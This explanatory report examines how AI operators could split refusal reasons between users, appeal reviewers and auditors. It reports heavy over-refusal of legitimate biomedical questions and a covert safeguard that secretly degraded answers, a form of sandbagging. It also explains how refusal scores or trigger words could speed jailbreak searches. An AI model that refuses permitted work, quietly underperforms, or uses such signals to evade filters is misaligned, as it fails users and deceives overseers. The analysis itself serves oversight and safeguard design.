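# Tiered and Escrowed Disclosure of AI Refusal Reasons

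## What is a split between the reasons a user gets and the reasons a reviewer gets?

When an AI system refuses a request, its operator can give the user a short reason, often a single label, and log a fuller one for reviewers who check refusals. The refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate safety filter. Splitting the reasons this way lets reviewers examine and correct refusals without giving the user a full explanation, which may show an attacker what to change before trying again.

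Refusals by Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, show how hard it can be for outsiders to explain an unexamined refusal. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight sets of biomedical questions. It refused 17.4% of a set modeled on US medical licensing exams and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases, while two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. The researchers tried five explanations. Disease area was the best, but it could not explain why the model answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's published biology filter was triggering far outside its stated scope or an unpublished safeguard was causing the refusals.

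Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, probably explains most of the refusals. The company had deliberately launched the model with a filter so broad that it stopped almost all biology queries. The same post announced a retrained filter that, in Anthropic's tests, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% (a fallback sends a refused request to a less capable model). Anthropic was the party that could see the reason for the refusals, and it was also the one that reduced them.

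Anthropic has also described a drawback of disclosure, which applies even when users learn only that a request was refused. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with building rival frontier models, without telling users. Anthropic made that safeguard visible after an outcry, and Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted its explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company argued that hidden safeguards can be narrower and so affect fewer innocent requests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more legitimate requests refused while Anthropic refined the filters.

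The conflict is older than chatbots. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, pointed to tax audits and airport screening, where publishing the selection rule would help people evade it. They added that even if the rule were published, a person singled out could still wonder whether it was the rule actually used. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, found the same tension in research funding, where applicants who know the scoring rubric will write for it, yet the agency has to show which rubric it used. AI refusals are a harder case in one respect, because someone probing a chatbot can try again in seconds, while a grant applicant has to wait for the next round.

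### What counts as "the reason"

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, separates refusals that the model writes from blocks by a classifier, a smaller automated system that scores requests or outputs for possible harm and can stop them. A model-written refusal arrives as ordinary text. A classifier block arrives with a machine-readable refusal marker. (The page also lists error codes for inputs that fail validation or copyright checks.)

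When a model writes its own refusal, the user sees whatever reason the model wrote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by stated rationale. About 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. A reviewer would want to know which rule applied, and only the 6% comes close to providing that. The stated rationale is also model output, so "This could hurt people" may describe what produced the refusal, or it may be the sort of sentence that usually follows "I can't help with that". Model-written refusals are also hard to count, because nothing in the response marks them as refusals. Li and colleagues used a second model to label them, and its labels for whether a model had complied matched human labels in 95 of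 100 test cases.

A classifier block contains no such prose unless the operator adds some. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one such system. A probe that takes little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier, which makes the final decision. Anthropic writes rules about allowed and disallowed content, generates training examples from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The system therefore doesn't need to look up the rules when it refuses. It refuses because a score crossed a threshold, and anyone who wants to name the rule behind a particular block has to interpret that score, which is usually but not always easy. Over a month of traffic on one model, this system refused 0.05% of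 harmless queries.

### The layers of a reason

An invented example helps here. A university laboratory has drafted a virology paper comparing how well two strains of a common-cold virus grow in cell culture. It pastes the draft into an AI system and asks for help tightening the methods section. A classifier blocks the request, and the laboratory sees the label "bio" with one sentence of boilerplate. The operator's log holds the full reason record: the request, the rule applied, the scores and thresholds, the system versions and any stated reasoning. (The laboratory, its request, the rule and the numbers are all made up.) From the outside in, the reason has these layers:

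1. That a refusal occurred. The laboratory knows this much, which users of Fable 5's original hidden safeguard did not.
2. The refusal category, "bio", a short label that names the policy area and nothing more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a label of just this kind.
3. The rule, say "detailed laboratory methods for growing human viruses".
4. The feature of the request that mattered: one paragraph on culture conditions, and perhaps a few words within it.
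5. The score against the threshold, 0.81 where the operator blocks anything above 0.70.
6. The model's reasoning. In this case there is none, because the classifier acted before the model wrote anything.

Okonkwo and colleagues found this last layer in 39 of the 305 refusals they examined on one set of specialist exam questions. Those 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had stopped partway, while the other 266 came back empty.

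Auditors and attackers probably both want the fourth layer most. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, found that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. A routine task with flagged keywords may be refused, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file may pass. An auditor or attacker who could see which words triggered the laboratory's refusal would quickly spot this flaw, and the attacker would then know which words to drop.

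It is also unclear whether the laboratory's refusal is a malfunction. The request is legitimate, so the refusal is a false positive in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic deliberately counts virology as dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm, and its updated filter still sends such work to a weaker model. If the invented operator has a similar policy, the classifier worked as intended, and the laboratory's objection is to the rule. Nobody can tell from the word "bio" whether the classifier made a mistake or followed the policy.

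### Tiers, escrow and delay

Tiered disclosure gives different parties different amounts of detail about the same refusal, depending on their role. US courts have considered something similar for sealed surveillance orders. A judge proposed publishing a cover sheet with some facts about each case while keeping the contents secret, and *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a cryptographic version of that proposal.

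Tiering leaves open who holds the full record. In the simplest scheme, the operator holds it, and the auditor has to trust whatever the operator hands over. Escrow instead keeps the full reason sealed under a third party's control or a shared key until stated conditions are met or a set time has passed. The idea comes from commerce, where an escrow agent holds a payment until both sides have done their part. In computing, IT Law Wiki's *Key escrow* describes the same arrangement for decryption keys, which an authorized third party can obtain in certain circumstances.

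Under delayed release, the operator or escrow holder shows a layer to a wider audience once that layer has lost most of its value to attackers, for instance after the operator retires the classifier version that made the decision. This works only to the extent that the new version does not share the old one's blind spots, and a retrained classifier may well share some. A scheme can combine tiers, escrow and delay, or use one alone. For example, an operator that publishes every record after two years and shows nobody anything before then uses only delay.

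These designs often use hashes, commitments and encryption keys. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes and does not by itself reveal the data. But a refusal record has few plausible values, so an outsider could hash every combination of category and score and look for a match. A commitment, which Kroll and colleagues call "the digital equivalent of a sealed document", prevents this by adding a secret random value to the record before hashing it. The operator publishes the hash and later reveals the record and the secret value, so anyone can check that they match the hash. An encryption key is a string of data that scrambles or unscrambles a file, so whoever holds the key controls who reads the file.

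A commitment can confirm a record but cannot reproduce it, so somebody has to keep the record itself. *Mandato* (2026), a logging design for AI agents, logs commitments to sensitive values instead of the values themselves, which allows later disclosure without storing personal data in bulk. An escrow scheme for refusals would normally include an encrypted copy too, so that the record survives even if the operator wants to get rid of it.

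For the virology laboratory, one possible arrangement (also invented) looks like this:

| Party | What it sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory (user) | The refusal, the category "bio", a way to appeal, and a commitment to the full reason record | At once |
| Appeal reviewer | The full reason record for this one refusal | When the laboratory appeals |
| Auditor | Full reason records for a large sample of refusals, with names removed | Every quarter |
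| The public | Counts of refusals and successful appeals by category; the wording of retired rules | Every quarter; rules a year after retirement |

An appeal reviewer decides whether one refusal was right, while an auditor examines many refusals to judge whether the system works as its operator says. Bicakci gives both jobs to a single independent body, which may suit a grant agency. There is some reason to separate the jobs for refusals, since a reviewer needs the laboratory's actual draft and an auditor mostly needs patterns. The laboratory's row lists the least information, and a more generous operator might add the rule to it, since a written rule probably reveals less than the offending paragraph or the score.

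### Four tests

A split scheme is worth having only if users can contest refusals, reviewers can judge them, operators cannot rewrite the record, and attackers gain little.

A user who wants to contest a refusal needs more than a true statement of what went wrong. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 language models explain denials under exact rule systems such as US public housing admission. In one case, a family had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. The model mentioned only the assets, so a family that fixed those and reapplied would be denied again. Of 17,859 explanations that each stated a true reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant denied whatever they changed about the facts cited. The study tested fixed rules, not classifiers, but a laboratory that rewrites the paragraph that triggered a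 refusal could similarly run into another trigger.

A safeguard cannot freely tell people exactly how to change a blocked request so that it gets through, because reliable advice of that kind would also help people write a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked. The test for refusals therefore has to be weaker than the one for housing benefits. The laboratory needs a route to somebody who can reverse the decision, and enough information to argue its case there. A reassuring explanation is not a substitute, because it gives the user no more power to overturn a mistake. It can still be welcome, since people who got explanations in the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) viewed refusals less negatively.

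An appeal reviewer needs a record that supports a decision on the merits. A reviewer who sees the score of 0.81 and the threshold of 0.70 can confirm that the system followed its settings, but a review that stopped there would be poor. Bicakci similarly argues that when an agency has technical proof that it used its declared model and rubric on an unaltered application, the proof does not show that the evaluation was good. To judge the laboratory's refusal, the reviewer must read the paragraph, know enough virology to say whether it adds any danger, and have the authority to say that the rule is too broad.

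The operator has an interest in how its refusals look afterward. A commitment guards against later edits if the operator issues it at the moment of refusal, before anyone knows which refusals will be appealed, but it does not force the operator to open the record. Kroll and colleagues note that an operator can destroy the secret value or commit to nonsense in the first place, and observers will then know that it misbehaved but not how. They suggest that an oversight body could punish this and assume the worst about the missing contents. A refusal that was never logged is a worse problem. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft logging standard, Kamimura (2026) concedes that its records alone cannot expose a system that bypasses logging.

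The test about attackers should measure how much faster the extra detail helps an attacker find a wording that succeeds, compared with a bare refusal, which already reveals that one wording failed. Leaks can occur through appeals as well as through the reasons in the user's row of the table, because attackers can appeal too. If the reviewer replies that the paragraph on culture conditions caused the block, the reply discloses the fourth layer to whoever appealed, who could be someone posing as a laboratory.

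## What do AI providers tell a refused user today?

Anthropic already provides two of the items in the virology laboratory's row of the invented table: notice of the refusal and, usually, a category. It has a feedback button and a support desk for reporting mistakes. None of its documented response fields works as a commitment to a sealed record.

### The fields in Anthropic's response

Developers' programs reach Anthropic's models through an API, or programming interface. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a successful response with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal", so a developer who checks only for errors will miss refusals. Anthropic also returns refused requests in a batch job as succeeded results.

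A second field, `stop_details`, holds a category and an explanation. In Anthropic's own example the category is "cyber" and the explanation reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The sentence adds almost nothing to the label. Anthropic also warns developers that the wording is unstable, so they should display it to people and not write software that depends on it. Anyone comparing refusals over several months would have to compare the categories, of which there are five:

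| Category | What the request could do, in Anthropic's description |
|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| "frontier_llm" | Help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Get the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer |
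| "general_harms" | Fall under any other area of the usage policy |

For every category except "reasoning_extraction", the developer documentation warns that benign work can also trigger the block, but the example response doesn't include this warning. A virologist who sees only the explanation learns that the request could enable harm, but not that Anthropic expects to block some legitimate research.

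The labels also vary a lot in breadth. "frontier_llm" covers a small corner of software engineering, while "general_harms" covers everything in the usage policy that the other four labels leave out. Li and colleagues sorted their test prompts using the 14 harm categories of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Those categories separate hate from self-harm and violent crime from sex-related crime. Under Anthropic's scheme, a person refused over a question about self-harm and a person refused over a hateful joke would presumably both see "general_harms".

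Some users learn only that a refusal occurred. If a refusal doesn't map to a named category, both the category and the explanation are null (empty), which Anthropic describes as "a normal, permanent value, not a placeholder". It isn't clear which refusals fit no named category, since "general_harms" already exists as a catch-all.

At the other extreme, Anthropic comes close to giving a full reason for "reasoning_extraction" blocks. Its documentation lists the prompts that usually cause them, such as a scratchpad section the model has to fill in before answering, or a "reasoning" field in structured output. Anthropic also warns that the words that cause the block may be in a tool description the developer has forgotten about. It suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, and tells developers to contact support with the request's ID if a reworded version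 still fails.

Anthropic can probably be this specific safely because the permitted request gets the user a summary of the evidence, which is different from the raw reasoning that the forbidden request seeks. The virology laboratory, by contrast, wants help with the same paragraph that triggered the block.

### What a fallback notice leaves out

Many refused requests still get an answer from a fallback model. Anthropic's own apps use the fallback by default, while developers have to turn it on in the API. The API response then includes the name of the model that answered and a block showing which model declined, which one continued and the category of the refusal. A separate list records each attempt.

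This record has a gap on later turns. For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send new messages in the conversation straight to the weaker model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Those later answers carry no fallback block, because no model declined anything on that turn. A developer can still identify them by checking the model name and the list of attempts. But if the developer's app only looks for the block, a user could get weaker answers for the rest of an afternoon after one flagged message, with only a single notice far up the page.

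Anthropic's own apps handle this better. According to Anthropic's support article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, users see a notice when the model changes, and the app labels the response with the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do.

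According to the same article, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results, files and content from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that they didn't type and may never have seen, and naming the category may not tell them where that text is. Anthropic advises that editing the previous message before retrying often helps, but this won't remove a trigger that is inside an attached PDF.

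The label also doesn't show how the user's account or the choice of model can affect the outcome. Anthropic writes that it is working to factor "account trust signals" into its safeguards, so the same prompt might be allowed from one account and blocked from another. The filters also differ between models. Dual-use virology questions fall back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, but Opus 5 does not fall back to another model for biology questions, so the meaning of a "bio" label depends on which model issued it.

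This information may not reach the user. When someone uses a product that another company has built on Claude, the category goes to that company's software, and the company decides what to display. Anthropic encourages developers to write their own friendly messages for refusals. A laboratory using a third-party writing assistant might see "bio" or "Sorry, something went wrong. Please try again."

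### Refusals without fields, and other providers' labels

Anthropic's API provides the structured fields only for classifier blocks, so an audit that collected only responses marked "refusal" would miss every refusal the model wrote itself. The user may well learn more from those refusals, because the model can write a paragraph about its concerns, while the classifier supplies one word.

Li and colleagues found the reverse problem. In 77% of cases they received a message that did not do what the prompt asked. In another 2% they received only an API error indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request. They called this "a maximally bare refusal" and left those cases out of the analysis because their scheme for classifying refusals required text.

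Other companies have used different formats. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service reported on four main content categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and gave each a severity level from "safe" to "high". Google's Gemini API attached a probability, from "negligible" to "high", to categories such as harassment and dangerous content. OpenAI's own API had a separate refusal field when a developer had asked for output in a fixed structure, but the field held a sentence from the model and no category. These formats may have changed since.

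The providers can't be ranked simply from coarse to fine. Azure's four categories split up material that Anthropic puts under "general_harms", but they had no equivalent of "bio" or "frontier_llm". A severity or probability level is a rough version of the classifier's score, which Anthropic doesn't return at all. A user who rewords a request and sees the level drop from "high" to "medium" knows that the change helped, even if the request is still blocked.

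### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has a "frontier_llm" label because its attempt to do without one failed within two days. The company released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with a 319-page system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. A passage on page 13 drew an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

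The passage concerned requests for help developing frontier language models, for example with training infrastructure or AI chip design. Anthropic would detect such requests and deliberately make Claude less effective at them. It named three methods: changing the prompt before it reaches the model, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and retraining a small number of its parameters. Anthropic would neither switch users to another model nor notify them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. In the excerpt quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

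Under this policy, an engineer who asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps stalling might get a fluent, plausible and deliberately second-rate answer. The engineer could blame its shortcomings on a hard problem, a badly phrased question or the model's limits, and might spend a week following the advice. The engineer would have nothing to appeal, because there would be no visible sign of a refusal.

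Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction to concern about speeding up other developers whose systems could pose similar risks without similar safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that enforcing this rule with classifiers avoids giving an advantage to the developers most willing to break it.

Some critics objected to the restriction, some to the secrecy, and many to both. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several responses. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. That complaint would apply equally to a visible block. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, attacked the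 "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", as Understanding AI reported. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called the hidden version a serious mistake.

Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model. The system card's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, show why. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, scored 88%. The card also reports that 20.9% of Fable's runs hit a safety refusal and finished on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which helps explain the lower score. An outsider running a similar test on tasks covered by the hidden safeguard would have got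 a low score and been unable to explain it.

Anthropic had told the public that it would weaken some answers, but it did not tell users which ones. Press accounts differed on how secret the policy had been. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found an undocumented rerouting of their requests, although Anthropic had documented the policy and the original version involved no rerouting. The general announcement may have made things worse, because it gave anyone with a question about machine learning grounds to wonder about every disappointing answer, even though only about 0.03% of traffic was affected.

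Late on Wednesday Anthropic reversed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time, and API users would get a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, removing the original passage. The changelog describes the edit, but readers who want the old wording have to rely on copies made by others.

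Anthropic argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower because it is harder to probe. It also said that hiding this one let it launch quickly with "very few false positives".

This is plausible for attackers, since it is slow and unreliable to judge whether an answer is subtly worse than it should be. But only Anthropic could check the claim about false positives, because a user whose innocent request got the weakened treatment couldn't know about the mistake or report it. People notice when a visible filter makes a mistake. On the Wednesday after launch, Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model. By the time its article came out, the same question got a normal answer. This is only one example, and the question presumably tripped the biology filter rather than the one for AI development.

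Anthropic writes that early prototypes of the covert methods also caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in deployed copies of the model. The version it launched didn't increase those signs. In interviews with Anthropic, Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some concerns.

The episode suggests that users expect, at a minimum, to be told each time the system withholds help. Anthropic kept the restriction and now explains it with a single coarse label, which settled the complaint about secrecy but not the one about the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but said that dropping the whole category would have been much better. But the evidence comes from two days of posts by researchers, developers and policy experts, who had more reason than most users to care about this restriction. Anthropic also introduced the notice and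 the reason together, so the episode doesn't show whether users would have accepted a notice alone.

### Published rules on admitting a refusal

Anthropic already had a written rule about what the model itself tells a refused user. The rule is in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its general-access models and which the company uses in training. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude doesn't have to share its reasons for declining a task "if it deems this prudent", but it should be open about the fact that it isn't helping. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". The passage also rules out sandbagging, which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

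The constitution requires the model to disclose the outermost layer of a reason and leaves the rest to its discretion. This fits tiered disclosure fairly well, but because the model decides case by case how much to reveal, two users with similar requests might get different amounts of explanation, for no reason a reviewer could reconstruct.

The rule also fits poorly with the original Fable 5 safeguard. An engineer who got a weakened answer was in just the position that the ban on sandbagging is meant to prevent. Strictly speaking, the safeguard did not break the rule, because the rule governs what Claude chooses to do, and Anthropic had altered the model's prompt or internals from outside. In the opening of the constitution, Anthropic also promises to disclose, in system cards for example, ways in which Claude's behavior departs from what Anthropic intends, and the passage on page 13 arguably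 kept that promise. But neither point would have helped the engineer.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised transparency mainly through the document itself. It promised further transparency when it significantly adapted a model's behavior, for instance through system messages (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) or because of local laws. It encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not generally require them to, reasoning that users could always get "a transparent experience" from OpenAI's own products. As with Claude, a user refused inside another company's app may learn only what that company chooses to pass on.

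OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since. An August 18, 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29 the company reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that models should be open about what they do and don't know. It also reported that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, so a user can't assume that a refusal today follows the current version.

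One of OpenAI's commitments bears more directly on hidden safeguards. In products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. A hidden instruction telling ChatGPT to slant its answers would clearly break that promise. The promise is among OpenAI's "red-line" principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the versions and found that the October revision left these principles unchanged.

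It is less clear that the line would stop something like the Fable 5 safeguard. Two of Anthropic's three methods, steering vectors and retrained parameters, don't use a system message, and worse advice about chip design might not count as a loss of objectivity. Anthropic's rule against sandbagging fits better because it covers any deliberately weakened answer that the model presents as its best, but it applies to the model and not the company.

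### How users react to explained and bare refusals

Experiments have mostly found that users dislike bare refusals. Wester and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Li and colleagues, found that people often rated brief denials as more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than denials that gave information or pointed somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Participants rated direct refusals without explanation worse than partial answers, which gave safe general information but withheld the harmful specifics. The partial answers cut negative perceptions by more than half. The user study mentioned earlier also found that explanations made people view refusals less negatively.

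Zheng's participants who got general information could use it, so their better ratings partly reflect that help and don't show how much a reason alone would improve them. A fallback answer from a weaker model might therefore soften a refusal more than a longer explanation would, though neither experiment tested that.

The August 2026 taxonomy by Li and colleagues shows which models give bare refusals, though it did not measure how users react. Three older models gave mostly bare refusals, with GPT-4o doing so in 92% of its refusals and two Llama 3.1 models in 77% and 68% of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 instead appealed to ethics, harm or the law in 92% of its refusals. Across all models, about 39% of refusals included some substantive alternative help, roughly the kind of response Zheng's participants preferred, and 55% only offered to help with something else.

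Refusals have also become blunter. In early 2024, more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models contained an apology, but by early 2026 only 0% to 4% did. Even on prompts about suicide and self-harm, which received the most sympathetic refusals, around 40% of refusals described the request as wrong in some way. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the distress of someone who already feels ashamed.

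The type of reason probably matters most when the refusal is a mistake. A moral explanation implies that the person asking did something wrong. That is fair to someone who wanted a tutorial on stabbing people, but for the virology laboratory, a paragraph about the ethics of biological weapons would be a false accusation, and the single word "bio" might be easier to accept. The experiments by Wester and Zheng compared sentences and paragraphs, so we can still only guess how people respond to a one-word category.

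## How much does a stated reason help someone search for a way past a safeguard?

A one-word category may not satisfy the person who gets it, but it gives an attacker little help. Information theory offers a way to estimate how little, by measuring messages in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand.

### Counting the bits in a refusal

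Anyone who sends a request learns at least whether the system answered or refused. That gives them at most 1 bit of information, and usually less. If 99 of every 100 attempts fail, the sender already expects a failure, so the average attempt yields about 0.08 bits.

A category adds to this. Anthropic's API has six possible labels, counting the five categories and the empty value. If all six were equally likely, the label would add log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, per refusal. But people generally know what they asked about. If the virology laboratory expects "bio" with 95% probability and each of the other five labels with 1%, the label adds an average of about 0.4 bits per refusal. This average is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over the six labels, where p is each label's probability. "Bio" contributes about 0.07 bits and the other five together about 0.33.

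Most of that 0.4 comes from rare, unexpected reasons. The laboratory learns almost nothing from seeing "bio". Seeing "frontier_llm" would carry 6.6 bits and suggest that something odd had happened, perhaps because of a stray passage in an attached file. Attackers usually know which policy area they are probing, so they probably get fewer such surprises than honest users do.

More detailed reasons have higher ceilings. The table includes the score from the invented example, where the operator blocks anything above 0.70.

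| What the user learns | Average information, at most |
|---|---|
| Whether the system answered or refused | 1 bit |
| Which of six labels applies, all equally likely | 2.6 bits |
| Which of six labels applies, one of them 95% likely | 0.4 bits |
| The score, from 0.71 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 | 4.9 bits |
| Which of 1,000 rules applies | 10 bits |

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to calculate how many attempts an attacker needs from how much each response reveals. They write I for the average number of bits a response carries about the one thing the attacker wants to know. To get the chance of error down to ε, they argue, an attacker needs at least log2(1/ε)/I attempts. Doubling I halves this minimum. For a 1% chance of error, it falls from about 66 attempts at 0.1 bits per response to about 33 at 0.2 bits.

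The formula can't be exactly right, because a perfectly reliable yes-or-no signal carries 1 bit and settles a yes-or-no question in one attempt, while the formula gives at least seven. But the measurements roughly support the proportion it predicts. Across seven language models, the number of attempts fell about as fast as the estimated information rose, provided that the attacker adapted to the responses. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand attempts. Those who also saw the probabilities behind the model's words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin didn't test refusal categories, and a one-word label contains far less information than any of the signals they tested.

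### Why bits are a ceiling

The formula counts only bits relevant to the attacker's goal, and a reason can contain many that aren't. Naming one rule out of 1,000 conveys up to 10 bits, but someone asking about growing viruses could probably have guessed the rule. The score conveys at most half as many bits but is probably more useful to the attacker because, like the severity levels mentioned earlier, it shows whether their last change helped. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that confidence values returned by commercial prediction services were enough to copy simple models efficiently.

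Research on explanations suggests the same. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied gradients, which show how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, one gradient reveals every weight. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, 10 gradients helped someone copy the model as much as 1,000 plain labels did. A gradient also contains many more bits than a label, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the kind of information rather than the amount. The closest equivalent in a refusal is the fourth layer of the reason, the words that triggered the block.

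More detail doesn't always help an attacker, though. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. Some processed gradients helped attackers less than raw ones did. They conclude that extra detail raises the risk when it preserves the information an attack needs. They also argue that studies should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation, holding everything else fixed. Many studies also changed the attack method, so their results overstate, or at least blur, how much the explanation helped.

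Operators might blur the reasons instead of withholding them, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, altering the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. In another, clipping, masking and adding noise reduced a different kind of leak, about who was in the training data, by 46.5% to 95%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data and images, with much less from text. The attackers in these studies also wanted to copy a model or expose private data, rather than get one request past a filter. The effects are unlikely to reverse direction for refusals, but their sizes may differ.

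### The safety margin

Distance from the threshold is an especially sensitive detail when the operator has deliberately set the threshold low. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that it would block more innocent requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

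The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A person who fools the classifier slightly may get help only with requests inside the margin, where that help is unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor in this sense. The more serious categories are narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behavior, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

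Even a minor jailbreak can have serious consequences for the operator. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more innocent coding and debugging requests. An operator with that experience has good reason to guard the safety margin as well as the dangerous capabilities it protects.

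Suppose the invented operator believes that nearly all dangerous requests score above 0.90, so the laboratory's 0.81 falls in the margin. If the laboratory knew this, it could stop insisting that its paper is harmless, which the operator already thinks likely, and argue instead that the operator should allow work like it. But an attacker who got the same message about a dangerous request would learn that the classifier had scored the request as probably harmless.

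Whether a request fell in the margin is a yes-or-no fact, so it carries at most 1 bit, a tenth of the maximum for the rule name. But it may be the most useful thing either person could learn, which is a reason to show it to an appeal reviewer and leave it out of the response to the user. The operator could still publish the share of refusals in each category that fall in the margin. If the laboratory read that 80% of "bio" refusals do, it would have a fair idea of whether its own request did, but an attacker would learn nothing about any particular attempt.

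### What hiding a rule does to honest people

Computer scientists have studied a milder version of this conflict as strategic classification. A decision-maker, such as a bank, picks a rule for judging applicants. Applicants then spend effort or money to change what the bank sees, for instance by opening a credit card to look more creditworthy. Hardt and colleagues, who set out the standard model in 2016, assumed that applicants know the rule. They thought secrecy was "not a robust solution" because details may leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Withholding the reasons for AI refusals has the same limit, since someone can search for a way past a safeguard just by seeing which requests are refused.

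In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues studied what happens when a bank hides its lending rule and applicants have to infer it from other people's results. They define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate with a hidden rule minus its error rate with a public one. On 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, this difference was about 9 percentage points when applicants had few past decisions to learn from, and still about 4 points when each had 4,096.

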